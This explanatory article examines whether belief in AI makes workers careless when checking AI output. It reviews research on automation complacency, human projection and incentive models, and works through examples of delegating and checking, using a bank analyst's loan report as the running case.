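# Does belief in AI make workers careless? Over-trust, unchecked work and the incentives behind them

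## What over-trust and careless delegation mean

Over-trust in artificial intelligence (AI) means believing that an AI system is more reliable at a task than it is. Office workers now use AI to draft reports, write code and answer customers, and critics have argued that over-trust makes people careless, so that they stop looking for errors and pass on work that nobody has read. Researchers studied much the same worry in cockpits and chemical plants decades before computers could write essays on request.

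An analyst at a bank might ask an AI system for a ten-page report on a company that wants a loan. The draft arrives in two minutes and looks complete, but one of the figures is wrong. She sends the draft to the credit committee without reading it.

A worker who sends out an AI-drafted report without checking it may have thought the draft was right. She may have doubted it but sent it anyway, because comparing ten pages with the company's accounts would have taken her whole afternoon. Or she may have known that her manager counts the reports she finishes each week and that nobody counts the errors she finds. An outsider would see the same unchecked report with the same wrong figure in each case, but the remedies differ. If she thought the draft was right, it could help to tell her how often the system errs. If she doubted it, she already knows the system makes mistakes and needs a quicker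 way to check for them. If her manager rewards speed, the manager has to change how her work is judged.

Regular users of AI give different reasons for not checking its work. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 of them about times they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. One had checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another said of working in a rush, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." A user who approved work without looking at it said they knew this was bad practice, and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Neither 12 people's memories nor opinion polls can show how common each motive is, but bankers seem to worry about more than one. In *Another potential AI problem*, an article in the trade publication American Banker, 34% of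 230 US bank professionals named deference to the machine as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, and 27% named misaligned incentives.

### The chain from hype to harm

The claim that belief in AI makes workers careless needs four things to hold:

1. Hype raises people's belief in what AI can do.
2. Higher belief lowers the effort they put into checking, meaning the search for errors in AI output before anyone uses it.
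3. Less checking lets errors through.
4. Those errors do harm.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. The analyst may have ignored the sales pitches and formed her opinion from fifty good drafts in a row, in which case hype didn't shape it. She may believe firmly in the system and still read each page because the bank requires her signature. If she does skip the reading, the draft may happen to be right, she might have missed the wrong figure anyway, or a colleague may recalculate everything later. A wrong figure that gets through does no harm if it is in an appendix that nobody opens.

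Psychologists have long warned against taking the link from belief to checking for granted, though it looks the most obvious of the four. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They write, "Trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance." Time and effort also affect reliance. In their examples, operators who trust a machine still leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. For the same reasons, the analyst can distrust a draft and still send it.

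So each link needs its own evidence. For example, a survey in which enthusiasts admit to checking less would support the second link, but it wouldn't show whether hype made them enthusiasts or whether they missed any errors.

### Belief, behaviour and incentive

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They call trust calibrated when it matches the machine's real capabilities, which for a given task means how often the machine is right. Over-trust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them.

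An analyst's AI system might summarise a company's history well but copy figures from its accounts badly. If she trusts the whole system equally, her trust will probably be too low for the summary and too high for the figures. Lee and See call the ability to judge such functions separately "functional specificity". The belief that AI can do almost anything has very little functional specificity, because it barely distinguishes between tasks.

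Experimenters more often measure over-reliance than over-trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term for accepting incorrect AI advice, and uses under-reliance for rejecting correct advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also counts handing a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate. Over-reliance is a behavior, so researchers can measure it by planting wrong advice and counting how many participants take it. But that count includes participants who were in a hurry or didn't care, as well as those who believed the advice, so a high rate of over-reliance is consistent with over-trust but doesn't establish it.

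Two older terms describe how people behave around machines that usually work. Automation complacency is watching a usually reliable system less closely than its failures warrant. Automation bias is following a machine's advice over other available evidence. The analyst is complacent if she skims the report because the last fifty were fine. She shows automation bias if she sees a different figure in the company's accounts but keeps the AI's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on advanced AI, finds that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. If accountability does affect this bias, employers have some influence over it.

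Moral hazard, a term from the economics of insurance, means taking too little care because someone else bears much of the loss and cannot observe the effort. If the loan goes bad, the bank loses the money while the analyst loses little, and her manager can't see whether she read the report. Moral hazard doesn't require a mistaken belief, so she may know precisely how often such drafts contain a serious error and still send this one unread. A later section gives economists' formal model of this choice.

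### When skipping a check is careless

Careless delegation means giving AI a task and checking its work less than the possible loss to everyone affected would justify. Skipping a check isn't careless by itself, because checking takes time and effort and often finds nothing.

Suppose one draft in fifty contains a serious error, and a careful half-hour reading catches half of these errors. Each reading then has a one in a hundred chance of catching an error. If the draft summarises a routine meeting and an error would waste ten minutes of a colleague's time, the reading saves six seconds on average, so skipping it is reasonable. If the draft supports a loan and an error could cost the bank $500,000, the same reading is worth $5,000 on average. Skipping it is then careless, even though the system, its error rate and the analyst's opinion of it are the same in both cases.

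Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, gave American Banker a hypothetical example of checking that takes too long. An AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) prepares loan documents in three minutes, and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. The bank would have done better to have the person write the documents.

Under this definition, whether delegation is careless depends on the decision at the time, so a good outcome doesn't excuse it. On the numbers above, the analyst could skip reading the loan report and lose nothing by it in 99 cases out of 100, and a department could work that way for a long time without an accident. It also depends on how much someone checks, not on their character. An analyst who sincerely over-trusts the system and checks only as much as her belief seems to warrant is delegating carelessly,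 but one who over-trusts it only with meeting notes is not.

### What earlier research found about watching machines

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working. Bainbridge thought this close to impossible. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators monitor even less well when the controller has performed acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Operators also lose their skill at running the plant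 through lack of practice, yet they must take over in an emergency, when the job is hardest.

These limits of attention and memory would apply even to an operator with perfectly calibrated trust, plenty of time and a conscientious employer, which makes it hard to attribute every missed fault to belief or incentives. Bainbridge also reported an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

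*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) supplied much of the vocabulary that later researchers use. It defines misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as neglect of it, commonly after too many false alarms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's lapse may have started with a manager's decision.

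Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the machine fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. They give attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias. Busy people have to take attention away from something, and a machine that rarely fails is a natural choice, which doesn't quite fit the popular picture of a worker dazzled by technology.

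### Fluent text and AI agents

An AI-generated report doesn't change while an analyst reviews it, so the analyst, unlike Bainbridge's operator, can read it slowly, open the sources or ask a colleague. The half-hour limit on watching a display where little happens therefore doesn't directly apply.

In other respects, oversight has become harder, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes. The overseer of an older system had a single output to judge, such as a risk score. A language model produces long text or code, often with no single correct answer to compare it with, and some users take fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a wrong paragraph from a language model can read as well as a right one. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed became more careful only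 after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

An AI agent may act without producing a draft for anyone to read. Suppose the analyst's system fetches the accounts, fills in the spreadsheet, updates the bank's records and emails the committee. It may ask for her approval at several points, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" that follows, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. An agent can also delete a file or move money before anyone has looked, which leaves less time to catch an error before it does harm.

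Dissanayake and colleagues then watched 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily identified mistakes that caused visible failures, but they often missed faults in code that passed the available checks, and stayed confident in it. Many of them had checked something, but not what would have exposed the fault, so more checking of the same kind might not have helped.

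### Hype and justified confidence

Hype here means claims that exceed actual performance. Such claims can still be accurate. In Hall's example, the agent prepares the documents in three minutes, but verifying them takes 11 hours. A salesman who mentions only the three minutes is hyping the agent, though he says nothing false. Hall sees commercial pressure to leave out the verification time.

Confidence in AI is justified when the system's record supports it. AI systems have improved quickly, as a later section documents, so an analyst who formed her opinion two years ago may now trust them too little and spend time checking drafts that no longer need it. A claim that was hype in the spring can be accurate by the winter. She needs to know how often the current system gets this task right. She can't learn that from forecasts, and could misjudge the draft on her desk even if she is right about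 where the technology is heading.

Workers may also check less because they have correctly noticed that a system has improved. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told American Banker that the output has become so good that he can see verification not happening as it should. Whether workers then check too little depends on what they use the system for. If errors become ten times rarer but a bank gives the system loans a hundred times larger, each check is worth ten times as much as before.

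## The view that belief in AI makes workers careless

People who hold this view argue that AI work goes unread because workers who expect no errors have no reason to look for any. In their account, this can happen even when workers aren't lazy, rushed or badly managed.

A mistaken belief about AI could by itself lead the bank analyst to send her loan report unread, even if she cared about the bank's money as if it were her own. In the earlier calculation, a half-hour reading was worth $5,000, assuming that one draft in fifty has a serious error and that such an error could lose the bank $500,000. If she believes that only one draft in 5,000 has such an error, she will value the reading at $50, which may be less than the bank pays her for half an hour. If she also thinks an error would cost $50,000, she will value the reading at $5.

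But to get there, she has to be wrong about the error rate by a factor of a hundred. Anyone defending this view has to explain how a sensible person could be that wrong.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people expect an AI that solves a hard problem to solve easier ones too. They call this habit human projection. The assumption is reasonable for a colleague, but they argue that it can fail badly for AI. ChatGPT, for example, passed an MBA course but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

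Their model of the habit has two parts. People assume that anyone or anything doing a task has a single level of ability, so the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success on a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. People also misjudge which tasks are difficult for AI:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

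Here λ is the degree of projection and lies between 0 and 1. At 0, a person judges each task by how hard it really is for the AI system, and at 1, only by how hard it is for people.

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it got about a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty, including problems that almost everyone got right.

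The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, with a bonus for accuracy. The estimates averaged about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. Of all the estimates, 43% were exactly 100%.

Yet their overall average estimate was 80%, almost exactly right. A pollster who asked these people how good ChatGPT was at mathematics in general would have found their trust well calibrated. If they had used it at work, they would have been most tempted to skip checking its simple sums, where they overrated it.

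Participants also saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and then estimated its chance of solving another. Success on a problem that people find hard raised their estimates more than success on an easy one. An impressive feat could therefore lead to general over-trust. For example, a manager who reads that an AI system has solved a famous maths problem may conclude that it is certain to copy a column of figures correctly.

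Dreyfuss and Raux ran a longer experiment with 117 people to test whether experience corrects the mistake. In each of 60 rounds, participants chose whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or to an AI system, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. The AI system solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give AI only the hard ones. After all 60 rounds, 34% of those who had dealt with a humanlike version of the system still gave it both kinds. For every hundred easy problems, that choice produced 12 fewer correct answers than giving them to humans.

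The model predicts this all-or-nothing pattern. Someone who sees AI beat humans at the hard problems infers that it has more ability and so should be better at the easy ones too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) supports that reading. It found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

Projection can also make people trust AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was highly accurate overall. Some answers were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as giving advice on baby food in reply to the same question. The strange answers were no less useful, but trust fell 75% more among the parents who saw them, and only 39% of those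 parents asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

So projection leads people to over-trust AI if they hear mostly about its feats, and to distrust it if they hear mostly about its blunders. Hype could change which they hear more about, since a company has every reason to publicise its system's feats. But silly mistakes also spread widely, as the strawberry example did.

ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux didn't claim that its scores describe the best systems. If newer systems fail fewer easy problems, assuming that they can do easy problems leads to fewer mistakes than it did. But people might keep making the same inference, which could cause trouble wherever the systems remain uneven.

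### Fluent answers

It is hard to write clearly about a subject one doesn't know, so a person who writes clearly about loan terms usually understands them. But a language model can write clearly about them and still get them wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may project any feature that is informative about humans, not only difficulty. In their example, a listener wrongly infers from a non-native speaker's basic grammar mistakes that the speaker is poorly educated. A banker who infers that the figures in an AI-drafted report are sound because its prose is faultless would be making the same mistake in the other direction.

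Their 60-round experiment offers some indirect evidence that presentation matters. Half the participants dealt with an AI system that had a name and typed out its answers in a humanlike way. The other half dealt with a "black box" that had the same success rates but no humanlike features. In the humanlike group, 34% gave AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so those percentages represent about 20 and 9 people. The researchers changed several features at once, but not the quality of the prose, so the experiment did not test the effect of fluency.

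Fluent prose can also cause trouble for a reader who doesn't trust it. When a junior analyst doesn't fully understand her material, her sentences often become vague or clumsy, and an experienced manager knows to read those passages more carefully. An AI draft may read equally well throughout, so the manager has to check all of it with the same care. That takes longer, and she may run out of time and stop checking while she still doubts the figures.

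### Failures that nobody has met

People tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered people the same gambles in two ways. One group read the odds. The other group pressed two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each one paid, then made a single choice that counted. In one gamble, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned from the buttons.

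Checking resembles the certain loss, because it costs a little time on every draft. Skipping the check resembles the gamble.

Much of the difference comes from small samples. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, and most people don't press for long. The analyst is even less likely to see a failure early on. If one draft in fifty contains a serious error, two analysts in three will get through their first twenty drafts without seeing one, and could truthfully report that they had never had a bad draft from the system.

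The people pressing the buttons at least saw every outcome. An analyst learns of an error only if she looks for it or it causes trouble later, so once she stops checking, she stops collecting the evidence that might persuade her to start again. Her confidence can then last a long time without being justified.

A worker who has never read any AI marketing can become over-confident after seeing twenty good drafts. If over-confidence usually develops this way, softening the marketing would do little. Telling workers the error rate might do more, since the people who read the odds in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment were the more cautious ones when a rare loss was possible. However, Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions did not prevent automation bias, which is a reason to doubt that this would work.

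### Usefulness and perceived risk

The analyst's calculation also depended on how bad an error would be, and people may misjudge that for a separate reason. They tend to think a technology is less dangerous if it seems very useful. In general there is no good reason to think this, because useful technologies are often risky, and people seldom tolerate risky ones that are useless.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues gave people short texts about technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. Some texts described a technology's benefits as high and left out its risks, yet people who read them tended to lower their estimate of the risks. Finucane and colleagues concluded that people judge both risks and benefits by a general feeling of liking or disliking. The link between high benefit and low risk was stronger when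 people had to answer quickly.

If the same thing happens with AI, a salesman could make a bank less careful just by showing, truthfully, how many hours the system saves, without claiming anything about its accuracy. The analyst might leave his presentation knowing how often drafts contain errors but underestimating the harm an error could do. She would then check too little, even though her trust in the system was calibrated.

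This is the least direct part of the case, because Finucane and colleagues asked people to rate whole technologies and gave them no work to check. Attitudes to AI may also be more mixed than simple liking. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Where a company's leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee, managers were more optimistic about it, but they also worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how the company would use it. People can evidently find AI useful and threatening at once, although worrying about losing a job is different from worrying that AI will get a figure wrong.

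### Confidence and critical thinking at work

The research so far explains how people might come to believe in AI too much. Supporters of the view also need evidence that people who believe in AI more check its work less, and for this they can cite a survey of workers by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. All of them used generative AI tools at least once a week, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), a news report on the survey. The workers described 936 occasions on which they had used AI at work, and said for each whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made that thinking take more or less effort.

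Lee and colleagues used the term "critical thinking" broadly, to cover setting goals and combining ideas as well as checking. The examples they gave participants included verifying the accuracy of code and checking the tone of an AI-written email.

Workers who were more confident in AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The researchers controlled for the type of task and for personal differences such as age, occupation and a general tendency to reflect on work.

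This is what the view predicts, and it comes from ordinary jobs rather than a laboratory. But it is a correlation, and it could arise in at least three ways:

- Confidence in AI may lead workers to check less.
- Checking less may keep workers confident, because they don't find the errors.
- Some tasks may suit AI so well that workers are rightly confident and rightly check less.

Only the first is the claim at issue, and the third isn't a problem. Lee and colleagues found that workers were particularly likely to rely on AI in routine or lower-stakes tasks, where less checking may be reasonable.

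The survey also relied on what people remembered and chose to report. A worker who says critical thinking took less effort may have skipped it, or the AI system may have done the tedious work of gathering information. No one counted errors in the finished work, so the survey can't show whether the confident workers let more of them through.

Workers also gave other reasons for not thinking critically. Some mentioned time pressure, some thought it wasn't part of their job, and others didn't know enough about the subject to improve the AI system's answer. A worker can have any of these reasons without over-trusting AI, so people who hold rival views can also cite the survey. Separating these explanations requires experiments that vary payment or feedback, which a later section describes.

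### The AI "employee" experiment

After their survey, Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment that measured checking directly. Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and her co-authors work for the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They gave managers five documents with deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers got budget documents and human-resources managers got job descriptions.

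Managers in each field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they said about the author. They told one group that an AI tool had drafted the documents, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee. In all, 813 managers gave usable responses.

Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference, as Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research initiative, also reports. The label mattered only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of those surveyed. In that subgroup, managers who believed they were reviewing ALEX-3's work did worse than those who believed they were reviewing a tool's:

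| Outcome in the subgroup | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Review score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer at a possible cost | 50% | about 72% |
| Share of responsibility taken by the manager | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of responsibility given to the AI system | 19% | about 27% |

The review score fell by about 16%. It combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her corrections that were right.

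Publicity for the experiment has made the effect look more general than it was. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) presents the 18% fall in errors identified and the shifts in responsibility as findings about managers in general, without mentioning the subgroup. Rogelberg's Fortune article, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026), does much the same. For most managers in the experiment, the researchers found little evidence that calling AI an employee did any harm.

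The subgroup was also small. If it made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, it had about 190 managers, or about 60 for each label. Wiles and colleagues found that neither company size, industry nor managers' own use of AI explained the pattern, but a result from about 60 people per group still needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

The experiment mostly tests responsibility rather than belief. Managers could see from the label who had done the work, but not how good it was. They then assigned more of the responsibility to ALEX-3 and less to themselves. They were also more willing to ask for another reviewer, even though the researchers penalised managers who asked when they had already caught most of the errors. A manager who thought the documents were sound would have had little reason to take that risk. The label also did not clearly change how confident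 managers felt about signing off.

Wiles reads the result the same way. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she says managers don't necessarily think the AI employee's work is so good, and she describes their attitude as "it's already not my job."

Belief may still have played some part. According to HCAMag, managers tend to assume that their company wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee, which is a belief about reliability. The descriptions could also have affected trust, because the researchers told managers that they had "recently started using" the tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager could reasonably infer that ALEX-3 had a longer record of acceptable work.

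The study also gives a reason to be careful with surveys like Lee and colleagues'. Among managers at companies with AI agents on the chart, 66% said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers. But they scored no better than the other managers when they reviewed the AI tool's documents.

### Testing claims about capability

To test the effect of hype alone, researchers would tell some workers, chosen at random, that an AI system is excellent and tell the rest that it is mediocre. They would then give everyone the same drafts and count the errors each group missed.

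Colaiacovo and Koning (2026) did the first half of this in a Harvard Business School working paper, which Buteau summarises in *AI Delegation Is a Management Choice, Not a Capability Test*. They asked 199 founders of North American technology startups how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled human, and how likely the founders were to give this work to a person, to a person working with AI, or to AI alone. They then randomly assigned each founder to see optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance, and asked again.

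Compared with the pessimistic information, the optimistic information raised founders' estimates of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to give the work to AI alone by about 4 points. So what people hear about AI can change both what they believe and what they say they would delegate. These founders already used AI heavily, and many sold products built on it, so the information may have affected them less than it would have affected newcomers.

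A 5-point rise in a worker's estimate of a system's reliability makes checking seem less valuable, and the effect is larger when the estimate is already high. If her estimate rises from 50% to 55%, she expects errors in 45% of answers instead of 50%, so a check seems a tenth less valuable. If it rises from 93% to 98%, the errors she expects fall from 7% to 2%, and a check seems less than a third as valuable as before. Hype about a system that is already good could therefore discourage checking more than hype about a poor one, provided it raises people's estimates by as much.

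Founders' beliefs about AI explained less than half of the differences in what they were willing to delegate. Founders who agreed that AI could match a skilled human on about half of inquiries still disagreed sharply about whether to let it work alone. On average, they much preferred to have a person work with it. Some may have been thinking of their customers or reputation, and others may have wanted to monitor the work.

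The founders answered questions about a hypothetical task and had no AI output to check. If the optimistic information was accurate, it wasn't hype, and delegating more might have been the right response. Colaiacovo and Koning measured belief and delegation, Lee and colleagues measured confidence and reported effort, and Wiles and colleagues measured missed errors after changing a job title. None of these studies varied how capable an AI system was said to be and then counted the errors people missed, so they didn't test the direct effect of hype on checking.

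## The view that workers skip checks because checking does not pay

Another explanation for unread AI work is that workers bear the whole cost of checking it, while their employer gets most of the benefit.

Reading the loan report was worth $5,000 to the bank. Suppose the analyst would lose a $1,000 bonus if the bank found a serious error in it. Reading the report has a one in a hundred chance of saving her bonus, so it is worth only $10 to her. If she values the half-hour it takes at more than $10, she will skip the reading, however well she knows the error rate.

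Skipping checks because workers gain too little from checking is moral hazard, which existed long before AI. But AI lets people hand in passable work with almost no effort, so a worker now loses less by not trying. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, an article about research by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, gives the example of managers who put less effort into finding outstanding job candidates once an AI system has too much authority over hiring.

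### A model of delegating and checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. A worker decides whether to give a task to AI and, if she does, how hard to check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She makes both decisions according to what is best for her. Her employer cares mainly about whether the task succeeds, and has more to lose than she does if it fails.

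The chance that the task succeeds is:

p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The first term covers tasks that the worker does successfully by hand, and the second covers tasks that AI gets right. The third covers tasks that AI gets wrong but the worker finds the error and then does successfully by hand.

The cost of the work is:

cost = d[C_v(s) + C_a + φ(s)(1 − p_a)C_w] + (1 − d)C_w

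If the worker delegates, she pays for checking the output, running the AI system and redoing the task when she finds an error. Otherwise she pays for doing the task by hand. The payoffs are then:

worker's payoff = b_W·p − ℓ_W(1 − p) − cost

employer's payoff = b_I·p − ℓ_I(1 − p) − ξ·cost

| Symbol | Meaning | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Probability that the worker gives the task to AI | Worker chooses, 0 to 1 |
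| s | Effort she puts into checking | Worker chooses, 0 to 1 |
| p_w | Chance that she succeeds by hand | 0.75 |
| p_a | Chance that AI succeeds | 0.65 |
| α | Her ability to find AI errors | Varies |
| β | Her efficiency at doing the task by hand | Varies |
| φ(s) | Chance that effort s finds an AI error, if there is one | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
| C_w | Cost to her of doing the task by hand | 5(1 − β) |
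| C_a | Cost of having AI do it | 0 |
| C_v(s) | Cost to her of checking with effort s | s |
| b_W, ℓ_W | What she gains from success and loses from failure | 8, 6 |
| b_I, ℓ_I | What the employer gains and loses | 14, 12 |
| ξ | Share of her costs that the employer bears | 0.3 |

Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the model's effects easy to see and didn't measure them in a workplace. The results therefore show what can happen when a worker acts rationally, but not how often it happens.

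The formulas also assume that checking never does harm. A worker in the model may miss an error, but she never changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

### A worker who gains while her employer loses

If a worker's efficiency, β, is 0.6, doing the task by hand lowers her payoff by 2. The paper doesn't include this case, so the payoffs below are a new calculation using its formulas and default values.

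If she does the task by hand, her payoff is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2 = 2.5. The employer's is 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.9.

If she gives the task to AI and doesn't check the result, she spends no effort. Her payoff is 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, while the employer's is 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9. She knows that AI fails more often than she does, but she delegates anyway because the effort she saves is worth more to her than what she loses from the extra failures. The employer loses far more from those failures than it gains from its small share of the saving.

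Whether she then checks depends on how good she is at it. If her checking ability, α, is 0.1, a little effort returns only about 60% of its cost, so she doesn't check at all. If α is 1, the first bit of effort returns almost six times its cost. The return falls as she puts in more effort, and she stops at an effort of 0.72, which catches 59% of the AI's errors.

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
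|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks as hard as she can, ability 0.1 | 69% | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Delegates and checks as hard as suits her, ability 1 | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

The weak checker chooses the second row and the strong checker chooses the last. Before AI, the employer would have got 6.9 from either worker. With AI, it gets 4.9 from the weak checker and 8.6 from the strong one, though neither has become lazier or holds a mistaken belief. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI makes the ability to check work more valuable relative to the ability to do it.

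The third row shows what would happen if the employer could force the weak checker to check as hard as possible. She would still catch only one error in six, and the employer would get less than if she had done the task by hand, so in her case the careless decision was to delegate.

### Why behaviour can change suddenly

In this model, a slight improvement in AI can make a worker switch from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

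This is because, for any given level of checking, each delegated task adds the same amount to her payoff. She does best by delegating every task if that amount is positive, however small, and none if it is negative. A tiny change in her abilities or in the AI system can therefore switch her best choice from delegating every task to delegating none, or the reverse.

With the default values, a worker whose checking ability is 0.1 switches from working by hand to delegating without checking when her efficiency falls below 0.72. At that point her employer's payoff drops from 7.1 to 4.9. Her own payoff is 3.1 either way, so she has almost no reason to notice her employer's loss.

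A better AI system can cause the same change. Take a weak checker who is more efficient, with β at 0.8. When AI succeeds 65% of the time, she works by hand and the employer gets 7.2. If AI improves to 70%, it is still worse than she is, but she now does better by delegating without checking, and the employer gets 6.2. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) also finds that more AI assistance can lower productivity when people choose their own effort, in a model where their skills or the system's reliability can change in response.

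The employer's payoff can fall even when a worker gets better at checking. If the same efficient worker's checking ability rises past about 0.35, she stops working by hand and starts delegating to AI with a checking effort of 0.75. She is no better off at that point, and the employer's payoff falls slightly, from 7.2 to 7.0, because she still misses about two-thirds of AI's errors. The employer's payoff recovers only if her checking ability improves further.

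Huang and colleagues suggest that such switches could explain why lapses in oversight sometimes appear abruptly. But the switches are abrupt partly because of their simplifying assumptions. When they add a burden that grows faster as the worker delegates more, such as the trouble of fitting AI into more of her routine, she delegates some of her work and the change becomes smoother. Real jobs also mix easy and hard tasks. A worker might switch abruptly on each kind of task but at different times, so her manager would see a gradual change overall.

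### Over-trust within the same model

Huang and colleagues also consider workers who misjudge AI, though the argument so far does not depend on such mistakes. In this case, the worker acts on her own estimate of how often AI succeeds, but what the employer gets depends on the true rate. Workers who overestimate AI delegate more, and more of them leave the employer worse off than they did without it. Workers who underestimate AI do more by hand, which reduces both the damage and the benefit.

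Incentives and over-trust can both explain why workers skip checks. In the model, a worker's gain from checking is proportional to how often she thinks AI is wrong multiplied by how much she benefits from correcting an error. Believing that errors are half as common as they are therefore reduces her checking as much as halving the benefit of correcting one.

The worker's own payoff might show which of these is the cause. If the efficient worker with weak checking skills thinks AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%, she delegates and expects a payoff of 3.8. She gets 3.1, less than the 3.5 she would have got by working by hand, and her employer gets 4.9 instead of 7.2. Over-trust leaves them both worse off, whereas a worker with correct beliefs who delegates to save effort leaves only her employer worse off.

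To use this test, a researcher must know how much time and effort the work takes and what the worker stands to lose, both of which are hard to measure. Huang and colleagues show how one might estimate them from records of a clinician diagnosing patients with and without AI. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases completely right alone and 15 with AI's help, in about a third less time. The AI system alone got 14 right. The estimate of the clinician's ability to catch AI errors therefore depends on a difference of one case between the clinician's score with AI and the AI's score alone.

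The researchers estimated what a correct diagnosis was worth to the clinician by assuming that the clinician had checked AI's output exactly as much as was worthwhile. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the model to data. It can't test whether people are rational, because that is one of its assumptions. The fitted model even implies that the clinician would have done better working without AI.

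The incentive view more generally has the same problem. Its supporters can explain any unchecked report by saying that the worker had too little to lose, and any checked one by saying that she took pride in her work or feared for her reputation. Testing the explanation requires changing what workers stand to gain from checking and seeing whether they check more.

### The price of looking for rare errors

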